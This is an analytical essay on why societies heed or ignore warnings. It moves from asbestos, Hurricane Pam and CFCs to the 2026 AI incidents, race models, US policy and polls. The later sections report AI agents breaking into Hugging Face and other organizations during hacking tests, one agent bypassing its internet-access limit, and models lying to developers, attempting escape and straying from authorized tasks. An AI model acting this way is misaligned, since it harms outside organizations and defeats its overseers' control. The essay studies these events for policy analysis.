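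Places that prepared less for Y2K provide better evidence of whether the repairs were needed. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries and small firms that prepared little had few serious problems, so much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that American and European companies had already corrected. Both sides can be partly right. Engineers found real faults in banking and telephone systems, but some organizations probably checked and replaced far more than they needed to, often because they feared lawsuits.

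### Asbestos and Hurricane Pam

Examples of warnings that societies heeded are easy to collect, but they give a misleading picture unless failed warnings are included. A chapter by David Gee and Morris Greenberg in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) covers one such failure, asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers in 1906, and by 1918 some American insurers refused to cover people in the trade. In 1930 a British government study found lung disease in 66% of the long-term workers at one factory. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but rarely enforced them, and it did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

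The failure to act on asbestos was worse than a failure to heed an argument, because workers were already dying. Most people fell ill decades after they first breathed the dust, so factories could earn profits long before the harm became obvious. Early inspectors had no systematic records of what happened to former workers, and companies could treat the lack of statistics as a sign of safety. Asbestos was also cheap and very useful, particularly for preventing fires. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved about 34,000 people in the Netherlands.

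In the second failure, the warning came thirteen months before the disaster. In July 2004 about 300 officials gathered in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an exercise in which an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans. The scenario included more than 60,000 deaths and hundreds of thousands of people unable to leave without help. Participants drafted plans for rescue and shelter but put off much of the work of finding buses and drivers. FEMA postponed a follow-up session because it could not find about $15,000 for travel. When Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, tens of thousands of people were still in the city, many of them without cars. Counts of the dead range from about 1,400 to more than 1,800.

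Rescuers used some of the plans the exercise had produced, and more than a million people left the area before the storm. But the improved evacuation by road owed much to Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, when drivers fleeing New Orleans spent many hours in traffic jams and the storm then missed the city. Those traffic jams seem to have done more to change the road plan than the exercise, with its 60,000 simulated deaths, did to provide buses.

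### Conditions for a successful warning

| Warning | Who had to agree | Cost of acting | Time from warning to action | What people had observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about fission | A few laboratories and journals | Delayed credit for discoveries | 17 months after the discovery of fission became known | Neutrons in a laboratory, and a war |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers and those who funded them | Delayed experiments and stricter laboratories | Under 2 years after the new method | No harm |
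| CFCs in sprays | Manufacturers and a few governments | Low | 4 years | CFCs in the air, but no ozone loss |
| All CFCs | Chemical companies and about two dozen governments at first | Moderate | 13 years to the first treaty | The Antarctic hole, before anyone had proved its cause |
| Asteroids | NASA and Congress | A few million dollars a year at first | 18 years to a search goal | Craters, and impacts on Jupiter |
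| Year-2000 problem | Nearly every large organization | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Over 20 years, to a fixed deadline | Failures in tests |
| Asbestos | Many industries and governments | Loss of a cheap, useful material | About a century | Sick and dying workers |
| Hurricane Pam | City, state and federal officials | Low for buses, high for stronger levees | Largely incomplete after 13 months | Earlier hurricanes and a simulation |

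A cheap remedy made it easier to act on the warnings about spray cans and asteroids, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for action. Organizations spent enormous sums on the year-2000 problem, while FEMA failed to pay for a few trips.

The number of decision-makers mattered most when any one of them could ruin the effort. Joliot alone could defeat the plan for secrecy in 1939. Repairing computers involved far more people, but a bank could protect itself from its own faults by correcting its programs, whatever other banks did. In Colo's model of expert warnings, however, each contributor gains from adding to a harm that everyone shares. CFCs fit this model, so the governments needed a treaty.

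Evidence that people could check for themselves helped societies act on warnings about the year 2000 computer bug and asteroids, and eventually about CFCs. The asbestos case shows that even deaths are not enough to prompt action if the victims have little influence and those who profit can dispute the cause. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), also blames inaction on politicians' short time horizons, which matter less when a threat has a fixed date such as 1 January 2000.

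The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases where private groups had restrained a technology with little government involvement, and found only six, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Groups seemed more likely to act when the field was small, the risk was conspicuous, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported restraint, and the government might otherwise step in. Some of these conditions come from experience. Physicists took secrecy seriously because of Hitler's conquests, and biologists worried about regulation partly because the public had come to trust science less.

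Seven cases are far too few to establish which conditions matter. If five are successes and two are failures, an irrelevant feature present in exactly five of the seven has a 1 in 21 chance of matching the successes perfectly. Someone who checks a dozen independent features of this kind has about a 44% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Historians also know how each story ended, so they may call a remedy cheap because people adopted it. Ord (2022), writing about the atomic bomb, advises treating such a history as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map.

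Comparisons within a single case are somewhat stronger evidence, because fewer other factors differ. Szilard made nearly the same argument in 1939 and 1940, but it prevailed only in 1940, when France was falling and the plan no longer depended on Joliot. The theory about CFCs was the same for spray cans and refrigerators, but governments acted about a decade sooner on spray cans, for which substitutes were ready.

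The known cases are also a biased sample, because people remember warnings that societies heeded or that came true, but mostly forget false warnings that everyone rightly ignored. Without a record of those forgotten warnings, nobody can calculate how often a society that acts on warnings would waste its money.

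## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

Years before an AI system attacked anyone outside a laboratory, some people who worried about AI expected a limited disaster to frighten governments into acting in time. Others thought no event would be clear enough to do that. In 2026, both groups could compare their predictions with real incidents.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for pessimism in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He started from a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When two people secretly working for the psychologists were also in the room and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it.

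Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. It gets people out of a building because everybody hears it, so nobody has to fear looking foolish by leaving first. He expected no such signal for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. He thought experts would always be able to say it was still far off.

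That argument is about how people would know that advanced AI was close. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubted that anyone could rely on a harmful incident to convince people that it was dangerous. They argued that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the system's weakness and offer a more intelligent model as the remedy. Alarming behaviour might also increase too gradually for anyone to react. AI systems had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and most people had shown little concern. A slightly more competent attempt would seem routine, as burned O-rings came to seem at NASA.

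They also doubt that engineers would learn enough from a failure. When a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA understood its spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and change the design. AI developers usually can't say in detail why a model misbehaves, so they train it further until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

One of their examples is now partly out of date. They expected COVID-19 to have ended the riskiest research on viruses, whether or not a laboratory had caused the pandemic, and noted that in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered. The American funding ban of July 2026 partly addresses this complaint, although it came more than six years after the pandemic began.

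Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a useful warning shot. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks as an opportunity to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians might use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). But they would have to want the ban beforehand, much as Kingdon's policy windows require a solution ready in advance.

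### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By late September, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites and that one had bypassed a limit on its internet access.

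In 2026, supporters of a halt to development of the most capable AI models proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The July attack met some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | What it requires | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Such an event could plausibly happen | It happened |
| Timely | People still have time to respond | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |
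| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weakly, since daily life went on as before |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly, since the main facts came out over six weeks |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Yes for much of the public, but not for those who had predicted it |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Yes, since OpenAI identified its own agents |
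| Backlash | It turns people against further development | Partly |
| Response available | A workable policy has supporters ready to act | Partly, since bills existed but lawmakers disagreed |

Past cyberattacks suggest why the third condition matters. In 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack did not reach the pipeline's control systems, but Americans noticed it more than almost any other. A more technically sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little impression outside the security profession. The July attack resembles the Ukrainian one because most people could learn of it only from the news.

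The July attack was unusually easy to attribute to AI. If somebody used AI to make a virus, investigators might never prove it, just as they still dispute the origin of COVID-19. But people who agree that AI agents carried out the July attack can still disagree about what went wrong. Someone who blames a careless test will want better barriers around tests, while someone who blames the agents' own tendencies may want companies to stop building more capable agents. Governments disagreed in the same way about Fukushima.

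An incident can also increase demand for AI, because a company that has just suffered an AI attack may reasonably decide to buy more AI to defend itself. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had misused its Claude model, it argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence against such attacks.

The condition that the event be unexpected needs refining, because a surprising event is evidence of a risk only if it is more likely when the risk is real. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that advanced AI will be dangerously hard to control. If she thought an incident like July's had a 90% chance of occurring by 2026 in that case and a 30% chance otherwise, it should raise her estimate from 10% to 25%. If she had given it a 2% chance in both cases, it would surprise her but leave her estimate at 10%. So a sceptic can admit surprise and still say that the attack only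 shows how badly companies run their tests. To change his mind, someone would have to explain why such attacks are more likely if AI is hard to control.

### Would a warning shot slow a race?

Even if a warning shot convinced everyone of the danger, competition might keep them from acting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system first.

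1. If the system is safe, whoever deploys it first gets nearly all the benefit.
2. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.
3. Each rival compares going first with letting the other go first.
4. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison.
5. Each therefore goes first whenever the prize, multiplied by the chance that the system is safe, is worth more than the cost of deployment.

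Suppose the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Going first is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. Letting the rival go first is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each side therefore prefers to go first, even though it expects to lose. If a warning shot persuaded both sides that they would lose 400 in a catastrophe, the two figures would become −66 and −80, and going first would still be better by 14. Tan calls this the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

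A warning shot could even speed up the race, because the more someone fears a catastrophe, the more important it seems to keep a less careful rival from going first. Suppose each side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%. Going first is then better by 24 when a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and by 54 when it counts as a loss of 400. Tan reads public statements by Altman, Musk and Amodei, who run OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as examples of this reasoning.

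The example leaves out the case where both sides wait and each gets 0, which is better than −6. Tan omits it on purpose, because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy. The model therefore cannot rule out that a warning shot would lead to an agreement to stop.

Tan also considers only a warning shot that makes the possible catastrophe look worse, but the July attack was mainly evidence about how reliably companies can control their systems. If the estimated chance of a safe system fell from 80% to 30% for both sides, going first would be worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 100 − 10 = −71, and waiting would be worth −70. Each side would then rather wait, because a safe system would be too unlikely to justify going first.

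According to Tan, a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the incentives. They could penalize only the side that deploys an unsafe system. In the first example, a penalty above 70 would make waiting the better choice. They could also agree by treaty to share the benefits, which would leave less to gain from going first. Tan concedes that no one could pay the full penalty for a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller one, deposited in advance, would still make deployment less attractive.

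*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a different model. A country can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which lowers its chance of winning. The results below come from the paper's formulas and assume two equally matched countries, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence.

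| How bad losing control seems, compared with how good a safe win seems | What each country prefers |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | To race, even if the other pauses |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | To pause if the other pauses, and to race if it races |
| More than about 8.9 times | To pause, even if the other races |

Here, a warning shot that raised the perceived harm of losing control from 1 to 3 would make a pause by both countries stable, although each would still have to trust the other to keep it. Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, international summits and new government institutes for AI safety. Those events show more official attention, but they don't show that any government now thinks a catastrophe would outweigh the prize.

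The two models differ mainly over whether one side's restraint makes everyone safer. In Tan's model it does not, because the rival deploys an equally risky system. In the other model it can, because the country that paused may still win, and its system would be safe. The second model better fits a country far ahead of its rivals. If two countries are level, restraint by one is more likely to leave the decision to the other.

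Some supporters of a halt think the main obstacle for now is scarce attention rather than incentives. They argue that most politicians have never seriously considered that an AI system might kill them too, and that those who did would treat the risk like a possible war, without waiting for a public outcry. Even a harmless incident could help by drawing their attention to the risk. The supporters cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But that example also counts against them, because the United States built the bomb after Szilard and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to it.

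### What companies and governments did

The companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. The incidents probably prompted most of this, since the measures covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong. But OpenAI had also warned on 7 August that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. It began releasing that model on 3 September.

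On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

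Later that month OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around the limit on its internet access during training. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

In September, President Trump rejected new restrictions on AI. On the 29th he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. Internal and external auditors would assess safety under the accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

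The states had passed their most important laws before the July attack. California adopted a law on frontier AI in September 2025, and by April 2026 New York had finalized one that takes effect in January 2027. The incidents cannot have caused either one, though they may affect how strictly officials enforce the laws.

Congress had also received proposals beforehand, including a frontier AI bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June. But in mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".

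### The midterms and after

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

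Attention to AI increased greatly, but much of it went to problems other than existential risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, rising electricity bills and the time children spend with chatbots. Voters can see a higher bill or a building site, so their priorities partly fit Wiener's prediction that the public worries most about dangers it has experienced vividly. The exit poll also covered AI and data centres together, so its results don't distinguish voters who feared extinction from those who disliked the noise of a nearby data centre. One new member of Congress, William Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

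Some of the proposals that followed deal directly with incidents. More than two dozen House members of both parties formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on responses. It resembles the permanent investigators whom Balleisen and his colleagues favoured after other industrial disasters, but it cannot compel companies to answer. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted mandatory reporting, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. Liability is one of the remedies that follow from Tan's model.

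In early December lawmakers still disagreed about what a final law should include and whether it should override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new group, Irreplaceable, began an advertising campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Most of the public supported that movement too, but the two superpowers never agreed to a freeze. Any new law on AI will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

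If Congress tightens limits on chip sales to China because of concerns about espionage, a historian could easily mistake the limits for a response to the July attack, because they too would restrict AI.

### What the public thought

Polls that repeat a question are the best way to tell whether the incidents changed public opinion, and they show little change. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

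| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI could endanger humankind | About the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is bad for society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The rise from 36% to 39% is too small to mean much by itself, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to four percentage points if each poll had about 1,000 respondents. The first poll was also taken after the July attack, so the comparison can only capture the effect of what people learned between the two polls. A real increase of three points in a month would still be fast if it continued. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a faster change in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September.

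Public concern about AI was already high before the incidents of 2026, so it had limited room to rise, as with support for a nuclear freeze before *The Day After*. In May 2023, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI threatened humanity's future. That July, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, found that 72% of voters wanted slower AI development.

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 record strong concern but do not show what caused it. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports the share as 64%. Quinnipiac University found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In 2023, 43% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The 30-point difference does not measure how much concern rose, because the newer question asked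 whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and far more people can agree with that than expect extinction.

The wording also matters when pollsters ask what to do about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely and that most preferred to slow it down. But 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. A temporary stop with a stated purpose is evidently more popular than a complete one. Most respondents to the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone who wants both a slower pace and a lead over China is in much the same position as the rivals in Tan's model, and would probably accept a slowdown more readily if China joined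 it.

The agents in the July attack went beyond what anyone had asked them to do, but the public still worried more about human misuse. Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. CBS News also found more concern about human misuse. The difference matters for policy because people who worry mainly about criminals may want better security and stricter control over who can use a model, while those who worry about the agents themselves have more reason to limit what companies build.

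Agreement on general measures was much broader. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. When YouGov asked how serious the risks were, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. If that gap widens, further incidents may affect the two parties differently, as California's wildfires did.

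### Was it the incidents, the warnings or hype?

The July episode does not look like hype, though some people dismissed it as that. They had some reason for suspicion, since a company can profit when people believe its products are formidable, and the agents were being tested on their hacking ability when they attacked. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and a publicity stunt would not normally begin with the victim's announcement. OpenAI also gave up training time and later withheld a model that it could have sold. It is easier to defend the narrower objection that the attack was real but is not much evidence about human extinction.

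The warnings are harder to separate from the incidents because they came within weeks of each other. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, and Amodei's essay and the other executives' replies followed. A person who told a pollster in late September that AI was dangerous might have been thinking of any of these.

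Answers to two of the questions barely changed between the spring or the previous year and the autumn. Both periods include the July attack and all the later warnings, so unless other news pushed opinion the opposite way, neither the attack nor the warnings had a large effect on those beliefs. The timing is more informative about the companies' August measures, because they came before the executives' appeals. In the Senate, one person's warning may have moved some members more than the attack did. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill largely because of Coxon's resignation. The report relied on unnamed sources close to the negotiations, who may have had their own reasons for telling the story that way.

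The incidents may also have caused some of the warnings. If the July attack persuaded an executive to speak out, part of the effect of his speech was due to the attack. A randomized survey experiment could separate the effects of incidents and warnings on public opinion, but not their effects on legislators or companies.

But executives had warned of disaster long before 2026. Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and in 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future would go very badly at one in four. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people, including Musk, signed an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. No leading company did so. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within weeks after their own systems had broken into other organizations. Szilard's argument for secrecy also succeeded only after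 events had made it more urgent. But the 2026 models were far more capable than those of 2023. The pauses were also shorter and narrower than the one the letter had requested, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them.
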